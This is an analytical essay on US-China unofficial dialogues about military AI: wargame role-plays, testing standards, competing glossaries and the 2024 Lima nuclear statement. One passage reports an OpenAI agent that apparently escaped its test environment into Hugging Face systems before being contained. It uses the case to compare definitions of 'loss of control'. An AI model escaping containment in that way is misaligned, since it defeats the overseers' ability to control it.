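Even a serious proposal for an error rate means little unless it specifies what the rate is a percentage of. If a weapon misidentified its target in only 1% of engagements, a force that used it 200 times in a day could expect two mistakes, and in a crisis one might be enough to cause escalation.

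### Green-Land and Blue-Land

According to the anonymous official, the Chinese tended to approach almost any problem by looking for big principles. The Americans wanted to get "from principles to practice". They used case studies and simulated scenarios to show that principles alone would not help the two militaries in a real incident.

One of these was a tabletop role-play in which the two countries had names like Green-Land and Blue-Land, so that nobody had to speak for Washington or Beijing. The nuclear dialogue had used fictitious countries for much the same reason. In the scenario, a weapon from one country hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The country that owns the weapon says it never intended this and the algorithm went wrong.

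The participants quickly saw that "nobody's going to believe either side" when two countries are as suspicious of each other as the United States and China. The victim's government would assume it had been attacked. The weapon's owner could prove otherwise only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

The role-play removes the first of the five assumptions about signals, that the sender intended the act, and tests whether the fifth, a timely and believable explanation, can repair the damage. The participants thought it could not. A principle, such as a promise by both countries that humans would always remain responsible for the use of force, would not have helped them. One country could say it had kept the promise and the other could disagree, but this would not establish whether the weapon had followed an order.

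The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". But the Americans used such scenarios to make a point about the limits of principles, and the outcome supported that point. The game is therefore weak evidence of what a real government would do, since experienced people were predicting disbelief in a discussion and no government was deciding whether to retaliate. It is better evidence that a game can help a stalled discussion progress.

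### How much a claim of malfunction is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why the participants were probably right. Suppose that Blue-Land's weapon has killed Green-Land's pilot. Before Blue-Land says anything, Green-Land's leaders think an attack is four times as likely as an accident, so they put the chance of an accident at 20%.

When the leaders receive some new evidence E, they should multiply those odds by how much more likely E is after an accident than after an attack:

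P(accident | E) / P(attack | E) = [P(accident) / P(attack)] × [P(E | accident) / P(E | attack)]

Blue-Land now announces that its weapon malfunctioned. It would say so with probability 0.95 after a real accident and 0.90 after a deliberate attack, because an attacker would also want to escape retaliation. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so the odds of an accident become 1.06 to 4 and its probability rises only from 20% to 21%, even if Blue-Land is telling the truth.

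Suppose instead that the two countries agreed years ago how to test such weapons and how to inspect them after an incident. Inspectors find a recorded fault that engineers can reproduce. Evidence like this would turn up with probability 0.8 after an accident but only 0.1 after an attack, since it is hard to fake. The ratio is now 8, the odds become 8 to 4, and the chance of an accident rises from 20% to 67%. (Counting the announcement as well makes it 68%.)

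The 67% figure still leaves one chance in three that Blue-Land killed the pilot on purpose. Whether it is enough to persuade Green-Land not to retaliate depends on how much Green-Land wants a reason not to.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds and on how hard the evidence is to fake. If the two countries were on better terms and Green-Land initially thought an accident and an attack equally likely, the same evidence would raise its estimate of the probability of an accident to 89%. If Green-Land started at 20% but an attacker could fake the evidence half the time, its estimate would rise only to 29%.

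Inspection can also make an innocent country look guilty. In this example, one real accident in five leaves no usable evidence. If Blue-Land has such an accident, the inspectors find nothing, as they would nine times out of ten after an attack, and Green-Land's belief in an accident falls from 20% to about 5%. Blue-Land would have done better to refuse inspections, if refusing had not itself made it look guilty. A military that is unsure it could prove its own accidents were accidents therefore has a motive to avoid such an agreement, even if it never plans to attack anyone.

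If everyone knew that Blue-Land's weapons often went wrong, Green-Land would find an accident easier to believe. But calling it an accident would be a poor defence, because Blue-Land would have known about the errors and deployed the weapons anyway. This may explain why an accident provokes retaliation even when the victim accepts that it was one, as in the research on AI errors that Just Security cites.

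### Testing standards and accident investigation

After the definitions and the code, the group spent its time on test and evaluation, meaning the checks a military makes before and during use to establish that a system does what it should. The result was a list of 22 practices, which *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* sets out in more detail than CNAS's summary. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

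Many of the practices are ones a careful engineer would want. Militaries should test an AI system in conditions close to those of its intended use, and test it again before using it somewhere different. They should check whether human operators can supervise it under operational conditions. They should also look in advance for catastrophic errors, particularly in strategic command and control, and have "red teams" attack the design to find unexpected failures. The text also distinguishes between the two troublesome words, calling for tests of the whole AI system and of how it works with "pre-existing platforms".

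Systems that keep learning after deployment get a separate warning, because they may enter states that nobody has tested. They would also make accidents harder to investigate. The software that killed the pilot may differ from the version that passed the tests, and if it has kept learning since the accident, running it again may not reproduce the fault.

The anonymous official particularly hoped for common standards of investigation. Neither government would let the other lead an inquiry into its military. The official said China would probably not invite in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The aim was for each side to run its own inquiry in a way that the other would trust to find the cause. The other side would also need to be confident that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. A death or the loss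 of a tank or ship could trigger an inquiry.

The final text is more cautious, saying that governments and international agencies "should consider establishing standards" for investigating "high consequence incidents". Such standards might cover which incidents qualify, whether an inquiry may cross borders, what classified information investigators may see and publish, and how much the public learns, but the text only lists these questions. It is firmer on testing, saying for example that tests "must" include data gathered in conditions as close as possible to real operations. The experts apparently found it easier to agree on how a military should check its own weapons than on what it should tell others about them.

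The practices do call for states to consider publishing some information in peacetime, including their doctrine for designing AI systems, their criteria for test rigour and accident severity, and their legal review procedures. Green-Land would then know what procedures Blue-Land claims to follow. But a country can publish excellent procedures and still order an attack, so these documents would carry little more weight in the calculation above than the announcement did.

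Only evidence about the particular weapon could shift Green-Land's view. Investigators would want its software version, its earlier test results and known faults, the sensor recordings from the engagement and the orders its crew had received. They would also need some assurance that nobody had altered these records since.

An enemy planning to defeat the weapon would want much the same list. Test results show when the weapon misidentifies its target, and therefore how to fool it, and the crew's orders show when the crew will hold fire. Guest and Williams worry about leaks from dialogues, which could, for instance, let a rival target a weakness or plan around a strength. Those worries apply more strongly to an inspection, because its whole purpose is disclosure.

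A sealed recorder might help, like the black boxes that Pugwash scientists proposed for detecting nuclear tests. Blue-Land would hand over only the record of one engagement, though Green-Land would still have to trust that Blue-Land had not tampered with the recorder. None of the 22 practices includes this idea.

The two governments could also start with an easier subject. An article in The Diplomat (2024) argued that they could share testing standards for civilian AI, which would be politically achievable and allow franker negotiation because it left security out. This is sensible, and officials who had compared methods for testing chatbots might later find it easier to talk about missiles. But it would not help a government that had to explain a pilot's death in the near future.

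### What followed Thailand

The group's next theme was generative AI combined with chemical and biological weapons. The anonymous official worried that a terrorist might use a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or its Chinese counterpart Ernie Bot, together with a biological design tool, which can propose new proteins or compounds. The official hoped that standards would follow, as they had for testing, but did not expect them from Thailand alone. This problem differs from the pilot's death because both governments have reason to fear the terrorist, and neither has to decide whether to believe the other's excuse.

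There is little public evidence of the series since 2024. In September 2025 INHR held its side event at the United Nations in Geneva, timed for the official discussions on lethal autonomous weapons. Zhang Ling spoke alongside American, European, Russian and Indian experts, all of whom had taken part in INHR's dialogue. The event shows that the participants were still in touch, but not that they had met again in private. INHR also supports Track 2 talks on AI and nuclear risk among the five permanent members of the Security Council.

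The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue later worked with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records four meetings between Chinese and European experts that the two organisations hosted in 2024 and 2025.

One participant credits Track 2 with helping to put AI on the agenda of the 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Participants also came to understand each other's vocabulary better, and they produced a draft code and a set of testing practices that they could recommend as norms. Neither text is binding, and the group left governments to consider which testing practices might one day go into a binding agreement.

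*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024), a commentary published shortly after the Thailand meeting, still expected the most productive talks on military AI to take place in Track 2, and considered simulated conflicts especially valuable. It doubted that a hotline for AI incidents would be much use, given the record of earlier crisis lines between the two countries. The role-play supports that doubt in one respect, since a hotline can deliver Blue-Land's claim of a malfunction faster without making it more believable.

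### Spies and the missing Chinese account

One objection to these meetings is that they give Chinese intelligence a chance to study well-connected Americans. The anonymous official suggested treating any spies as a fast way to pass messages. Shanahan said he "understands completely" why people are pessimistic about such meetings, and that he attends each one with his "eyes wide open".

The official's answer is a good one for anything the Americans came to say, but it does not cover information they would rather keep to themselves, and people who have run Pentagon programmes have a lot of it. Guest and Williams recognise that attending a dialogue may make participants more vulnerable to espionage, but they leave this out of their analysis and invite others to study it.

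Using spies as messengers also has a drawback. Beijing might trust an overheard remark more than an official statement, but only if it thinks the speaker did not know who was listening. Once the Americans say publicly that they expect spies in the room, a remark made for a spy's benefit is no more credible than any other.

The larger weakness is that this whole account of the role-play comes from the American side, and the part about Chinese participants changing their minds comes from one anonymous American. The account flatters the Americans, because in it the Chinese arrive with vague principles and the Americans teach them to be practical. No Chinese participant appears to have published another version. A Chinese account might well differ, as Yao Yunzhu's explanation of how the nuclear dialogue ended differed from the American one.

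The best evidence from the Chinese side is the white paper, which Chinese experts helped to complete and which includes the recommendation on investigating incidents. That fits the official's claim that the role-play persuaded them to discuss details, although experts willing to spend two years on testing standards may have needed little persuasion.

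## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue since 2019

Brookings and CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, and its participants had met 14 times by June 2026. The Chinese participants have published about as much as the Americans. The two teams have written glossaries and papers side by side, so readers can check whether they mean the same things by the same words.

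### Members, money and venues

The idea for the dialogue came out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, gave the reasons in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams. He said that people in both capitals were already talking about an AI arms race, and that the two governments had very little contact on the subject. He hoped that norms would emerge between the two leading powers first and then spread, as they had with nuclear weapons.

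The Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, pays for the dialogue. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy under Biden, leads the American delegation. On the Chinese side, CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, has taken part from the start, and its director, Da Wei, spoke alongside Kahl at the 2025 meeting in Dubai. After early conversations in Beijing, the teams met online during the pandemic and in third countries, including several times in Munich. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao calls such venues essential because researchers need to talk without worrying that attending will make later travel or academic exchanges harder.

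Both organisers call the dialogue Track 2, which is broadly right, though the Chinese team has closer ties to the state than that label implies. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels, one of whom, Zhang Ling, also took part in INHR's talks, and ends the list with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two professors from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology were also in the group that wrote the first Chinese glossary. If they count as serving officials, that part of the work was closer to Track 1.5.

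### Memos and briefings

The teams published nothing for the first few years, but they exchanged memos before the early rounds. Meserole thought the most valuable memos described how AI systems fail. If American officials believe the Chinese military does not understand these failures, they will expect it to rush unsafe systems into service, which gives them a reason to rush their own. A competent Chinese memo weakens that reason. Meserole said participants used the memos to argue against people who wanted to introduce military AI before it was ready, but he did not name a decision that changed as a result.

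Neither organiser seems to have published an account of who briefs officials on the dialogue's results. Some routes to government are fairly obvious, since Kahl recently ran the Pentagon office that would receive such a briefing and the Chinese team includes people from military and state institutions. CISS also draws on nearly 30 Chinese experts who meet between rounds, so the results reach people who never attend the dialogue. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the dialogue's work as helping to inform official discussions.

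R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, explained the demand for such briefings in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said officials do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and hope outside experts will do that work for them. Xiao sees a more serious "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about the risks of advanced AI but only governments can manage a national crisis.

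### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams found early that they lacked shared definitions. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the experts had reached what CISS calls a "joint interpretation" of 25. Xiao was encouraged by the example of the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

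The AI teams have not managed to produce a joint glossary, and in August 2024 they published separate ones, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms and each side defined nine of them. CISS's third report, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), covers only "loss of control". The Americans also added one term in January 2026, probably the same one.

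Three of the terms show how far apart the definitions are.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator could override it | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways humans cannot predict. "Acceptable" if it stays under human control, lets humans intervene at any time and complies with humanitarian law |
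| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to act lawfully. Designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators have proper training | Humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying a target and carrying out a strike |
| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system | The system fails to pursue the objectives humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

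China could promise never to use "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and still deploy thousands of drones that choose their own targets, because a drone with a working off switch lacks one of the five characteristics that define the category. Americans might think the promise ruled out those drones, and Washington would then accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Beijing believed it had kept. Some weapons also fit neither Chinese category. A missile that picks its own target and cannot be recalled, but never learns, does not have all five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon. It isn't "acceptable" either, because nobody can intervene.

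The American and Chinese definitions of human control could each accept an attack that the other rejects. An American officer might send a swarm of drones to destroy any air-defence radar in an area and claim meaningful human control, because the decision was well informed and the swarm had passed its tests. The Chinese definition would also require a human to confirm each strike beforehand. But an operator who approved a target every two seconds, with no time to check it, would satisfy the Chinese wording and fail the American one. CISS adds that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' concept, not an official military term. The difference between the definitions will matter if the two governments try to apply what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has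 explained how the agreement will work.

The Chinese definition of "loss of control" is much broader than the American one. It covers a drone that strays off course but still obeys a recall order, because the drone is not doing what anyone intended. The Chinese report even includes terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear or biological weapons. If Beijing told Washington that it had suffered a "loss of control", the Americans might imagine a system that nobody could stop when the Chinese meant a fault they had already fixed. If Washington promised to report every loss of control, Beijing would expect to hear about many malfunctions that the Americans would not think to mention.

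Xiao illustrates the problem with a real case. During testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was eventually contained with help from an open Chinese model. Under the Chinese definition, this was a loss of control as soon as the agent stopped pursuing its intended objectives, while under the American definition it depends on whether anyone could still direct or oversee the agent.

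Li Qiang, the Chinese law professor who wrote the entry, suggests borrowing two legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips or supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If a drone killed a pilot by mistake, the first test would probably place the drone under its owner's control, but the second would not, because nobody ordered that shot. Li does not choose between the tests. The owner would have reason to prefer the second, and the pilot's government the first.

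Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) criticises the two sides for still having no agreed glossary. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, thinks explaining the definitions matters more than agreeing on them, because discussing why they differ shows where the two sides see different risks. Dong is right that a forced compromise could hide a dangerous disagreement. But a duty officer in a crisis will not have time to look up two definitions, so the governments will eventually need to agree on at least the few words they would use in an emergency message.

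### What both teams accept about military AI

In late 2025, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson set out a model of how an AI crisis would develop. Three other members of the dialogue responded to it: Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow. In the model, a technical failure or a government decision leads to a harmful action by a military system, and the injured state responds. If the response also relies on AI, it creates another opportunity for failure.

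Sisson divides the causes into several kinds. A technical failure may be an error that engineers can identify, an error they can't identify, or a distortion of the system's signals by something in nature. A government may disrupt or destroy something intentionally, accidentally or without authorisation. These categories would help an investigator, but the injured state sees only the action and its effects and must decide how to respond before it knows the cause.

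The authors also discuss which dangers to deal with first. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness. In an invented example, an AI-guided patrol boat has a 10% chance each year of firing on a fishing vessel, which would do 10 units of harm, so its risk is 1. A false alarm in a nuclear warning system might do 10,000 units of harm, so it is the greater risk if its yearly probability is above 0.01%. Nobody knows whether it is, and Sisson and Sun both accept that there is no good way to estimate such probabilities.

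One alternative is to count the foreseeable ways each kind of system could cause a crisis, but this misses the unforeseen ones. Another is to start with the technologies closest to military use. Sun prefers a mixture, in which the governments deal first with nearly ready systems and keep watching newer ones that might arrive suddenly.

Kahl and the Chinese authors agree on several other points. Kahl and Xiao want to build on the 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl and Sun want the two militaries to give notice of some AI activities, and they want better communication after an incident. Sun also insists that human control must be demonstrable, because in many systems the operator provides only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Sun's position is much closer than the Chinese glossary to the American definition of meaningful human control.

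They disagree more about what has to come first. Kahl proposes measures that two governments that distrust each other could adopt now, such as exchanging principles for testing AI but not its code, giving notice of exercises with drone swarms, and agreeing how to check that a voice or message in an official channel is not an AI fake. A human would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea or in the air, and neither side would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. Kahl admits that checking compliance would be hard, because an observer often cannot tell military AI software from civilian software, or a drone that uses AI from one that does not. The openness needed for checks might also expose weaknesses to spies.

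Xiao, by contrast, calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and blames much of the mistrust on American export controls and talk of "winning the AI race". Sun supports error logs and joint crisis simulations, but also wants limits on the arms race and, eventually, international law. Kahl wants procedures that would work while the rivalry continues, whereas the Chinese authors want the rivalry to change. Michael Swaine described a similar disagreement between an American focus on crisis management and a Chinese focus on crisis prevention.

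Xiao, Sun and colleagues return to the subject in a later collection of essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Sun advises the governments to deepen the principles they have already agreed on military AI and not to rush into substantive military talks or technical cooperation. Following this advice would probably mean postponing the items on Kahl's list. Xiao has since moved somewhat closer to Kahl. In the September 2026 article, Xiao accepts that cooperation has to begin amid distrust and proposes emergency contact points for AI incidents. But Xiao still asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before official talks.

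Another difference concerns nuclear weapons. Sun says that other countries often cannot tell a conventional missile or bomber from a nuclear one, and that trying to separate them might be counterproductive. The Americans had worried about this mixing in the earlier nuclear dialogue. Sun would rather help each side judge the other's intentions in real time, which an AI failure would make harder.

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, an American and a Chinese author discuss acceptable uses of AI in national security. News reports that month, apparently about this paper, described a joint call for nuclear-style safeguards. The authors feared that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving a government only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. The News International's *US,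 Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) described the proposal as building on the 2024 statement.

Any such safeguard would need careful wording. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants both countries to consider its possible benefits. The governments might find it easier to ban AI attacks on each other's command systems than to restrict AI in their own.

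### Scenarios in Dubai and Munich

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the dialogue's scenarios. They began as simple hypothetical cases to get participants away from their scripts, and one of the first dealt with AI and the use of nuclear weapons. Later cases covered AI-enabled disinformation and the accidental use of a conventional weapon. Schneider wrote them so that either China or the United States could have been the country at fault.

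The two teams took turns proposing scenarios. Schneider found the differences revealing because each team tended to propose the scenarios that worried it most. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese also played on the same team, in a scenario where an AI mistake threatened to escalate a conventional war. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone stressed the need to keep a human in control.

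Mixed teams make it easier to discuss a shared danger, but they are a poor test of signals. If an American and a Chinese player decide together to recall a ship, both know why, and neither has to work out from the ship's movements whether the other country is backing down. An exercise with separate national teams could compare how each read the other's moves, but neither side has published results from one.

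More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. According to CISS (2025), the round focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. The experts used specific scenarios to discuss how to manage those risks, and compared what they meant by "loss of control". They also ran two scenario exercises, one on threats to national security from non-state actors and the other on AI systems that behave inconsistently.

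Inconsistent behaviour is the more difficult subject for relations between the two militaries. If a patrol drone has turned back at a boundary 99 times and crosses it on the hundredth, the other side may think its orders have changed, whereas an engineer might know that a small change in the sensor data can make the same software act differently. CISS has not published the scenarios, the players' decisions or the tiers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Dubai exercise included such a case or how the players reacted.

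More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. CISS (2026) reports that participants again worked on terms related to "loss of control", even though the Chinese definition had just come out, and on ranking risks. They also discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors, AI's effects on nuclear and biological security, and alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. CISS's summary mentions no scenario exercise or agreed text.

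### How the signalling assumptions fare

The dialogue has focused most on the assumption that the sender intended the act. Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent, since opaque and more autonomous systems make it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack. The American glossary partly covers this problem. One of its definitions of an "out of control" AI crisis is a situation in which governments have little confidence that they can tell whether another state's escalation is intentional. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical checks that could distinguish malfunctions from attacks, but does not specify them.

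Some of the proposals would help an explanation arrive in time. Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese team, wrote in China-US Focus in June 2026 that AI may leave leaders less time to decide, so Xiao's contact points could be valuable. Kahl's voice and text checks would show that a call came from the other government, but not that the caller was telling the truth, which was the problem in the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play.

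The American definition of escalation is a useful advance. An act escalates a conflict if it crosses a threshold that even one participant considers significant, so a government cannot excuse itself by saying that the act seemed minor to the people who ordered it. But the teams have not published a list of their own thresholds, and the Chinese authors use "red lines" in two senses. Sun means military uses of AI that every major power should forbid, while Xiao mostly means subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on.

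The published work offers much less evidence on the remaining assumptions. It contains no test of whether one team noticed a signal sent by the other, or whether both teams judged its cost alike. Xiao's request for a pause in sanctions would be a good way to test the second question. Xiao treats a pause as a basic condition for useful talks, but an American administration under pressure to punish Chinese AI companies might see it as a large concession and expect something in return.

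### Edelman and the sceptics

According to Edelman, the dialogue's advantage is that experts can explore where policies might overlap while both governments keep "total deniability" and remain free to use or ignore the ideas. Edelman also argues that the talks depend on mutual interest rather than trust, because neither country wants AI to drag it into a war by accident.

The dialogue's survival supports this. It has lasted through both Trump administrations and the Biden administration, although Xiao says new sanctions make meetings harder. The American side of the nuclear dialogue gave up after 15 years because official talks had not followed. The AI teams have kept going without making official talks a condition. Ryan Hass, who has taken part for seven years, says progress comes in jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

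But deniability makes the dialogue less useful for reassurance. If Kahl tells Xiao that the United States would never use AI to attack China's nuclear command systems, Beijing can't hold Washington to the statement. A credible signal has to come from a government, though unofficial talks can help design it.

Sceptics also doubt how freely the Chinese participants can speak. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) find that Chinese writing on military AI emphasises human control led by the Communist Party and uses ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security. The glossary fits that description, because its test for unacceptable weapons comes from a paper that China submitted to the United Nations. But the Americans took their definition of autonomous weapons from a Pentagon directive, so borrowing from one's government does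 not by itself show a lack of freedom. Schneider complains that the United States has published far more policy on military AI for people to discuss than China has.

Chinese participants sometimes disagree with their government or with one another. Lu doubts that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, while Xiao describes a fierce debate about this within China. Xiao has also mildly but publicly criticised Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda for the new official AI talks. Participants probably have some room to disagree, but not much, and probably least on China's own weapons.

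The sceptics have a stronger case on policy influence. Jiang (2026) says that an earlier US-China Track 2 dialogue drew attention to the danger of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but that its points did not appear in either country's policy. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had met nine times before the first official AI talks in May 2024, yet Hass calls those talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. This suggests that the teams' advice either did not reach the right people or did not change what they did.

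Kahl can cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as evidence of the dialogue's influence, since the teams had already agreed that humans should control launch decisions. If the dialogue helped produce that statement, it contributed to a shared norm, which is a much bigger achievement than two separate glossaries.

Shared interests also affect what the teams choose to discuss. The Dubai and Munich rounds prominently featured terrorists and other non-state actors, whom both countries fear. The teams may well make faster progress on this topic, but that progress would not help Beijing decide whether an American drone had crossed a boundary by mistake.

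## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had never jointly said this before. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already reached the same conclusion in private, so the statement is a good test of whether unofficial talks can influence government commitments.

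### From Woodside to Geneva

Official talks on AI came out of an earlier summit, at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the presidents "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), Wang, China's foreign minister, announced the same talks but listed them under global governance, next to climate change. The section on military and security matters covers the resumption of military contacts but not AI.

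The presidents agreed only to talk, though Washington had apparently hoped for more. Shortly before the summit, Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, said that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) describes high hopes for some kind of joint statement.

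The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists Americans from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither delegation included anyone from a defence ministry. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, according to the Chinese readout, as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The two sides issued no joint statement.

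The United States was still seeking China's commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. On the eve of the Geneva meeting, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. On 2 May Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, had called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". But Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reports that an American spokesperson would not confirm that the subject was a priority for Geneva. Two months later The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) called a formal pact "highly implausible".

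### The wording in Lima

Biden and Xi signed no joint text, so each government published its own account. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its official readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Less than four hours later, on the same day, it published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which a spokesperson added more detail.

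| Subject | American readout | First Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | The leaders "stressed" the same need | The leaders "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Consider the risks seriously and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
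| AI risks in general | Address them and improve AI safety | Not mentioned | Deal with them and make AI safer |

The nuclear commitment, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", has the same English wording in all three versions except for one verb. China's first readout left out the promise of prudence in military AI, but the spokesperson restored it the same day, so the omission probably doesn't reflect a disagreement.

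No version of the sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI. Its only link to AI is that it appears in a passage on the subject. Read literally, it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger without AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the American readout would present the statement as an agreement. He later told PBS that both countries would ensure human control "as a matter of policy", which is a stronger commitment than affirming the need for it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the statement a mutual declaration that did not amount to a formal agreement, so The Diplomat's forecast was arguably correct.

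### What the unofficial dialogues contributed

The best evidence for the dialogues' influence is *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published a few weeks before Geneva and at least six months before Lima. It records the two teams' agreement that humans must control, and be responsible for, "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". This shows that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle in public, but not that anyone in Beijing acted on their advice.

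The idea was also common by then. Paul Scharre of CNAS called it "a low bar to clear" in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024). A week after the Geneva talks, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (Harjani, 2024) suggested it as a subject for the next round.

The principle could plausibly have passed from the dialogue into government through people involved in both. Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, helped to lead the first three meetings (Fu and Allen, 2020, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*). Colin Kahl later took over the American team. But Kahl had been in charge of policy at the Pentagon in 2022, when the United States pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so the principle may well have passed from the American government to the dialogue instead.

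Participants' claims about the dialogue's influence vary widely. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl said the team was "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed a principle the dialogue had agreed on, but he did not claim credit for the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the meetings, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is hard to believe, because the teams published two separate glossaries, and only in August 2024, when by Sullivan's account the two governments had been negotiating for most of a year.

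The anonymous American who spoke to DefenseScoop made a narrower claim, about the 2023 agreement to hold talks. The participant said AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the summit's seven deliverables without Track 2, because officials have to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before they recommend it to their leaders. A commentary in China-US Focus similarly credits unofficial talks with "laying an important foundation" for the official ones. The explanation makes sense, but both sources favour Track 2, and neither names an official whom Track 2 persuaded.

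Officials' accounts offer little evidence that the dialogues influenced the statement. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how China's position had moved, he said he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making and added only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). After leaving office, he attributed the statement to more than a year of negotiation and called Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments (Sullivan, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, 2026). He also told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for AI talks that the presidents adopted. Sullivan has reasons to stress his own diplomacy, and he may not know what Chinese officials heard from their own experts.

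### American policy, Russia and a last summit

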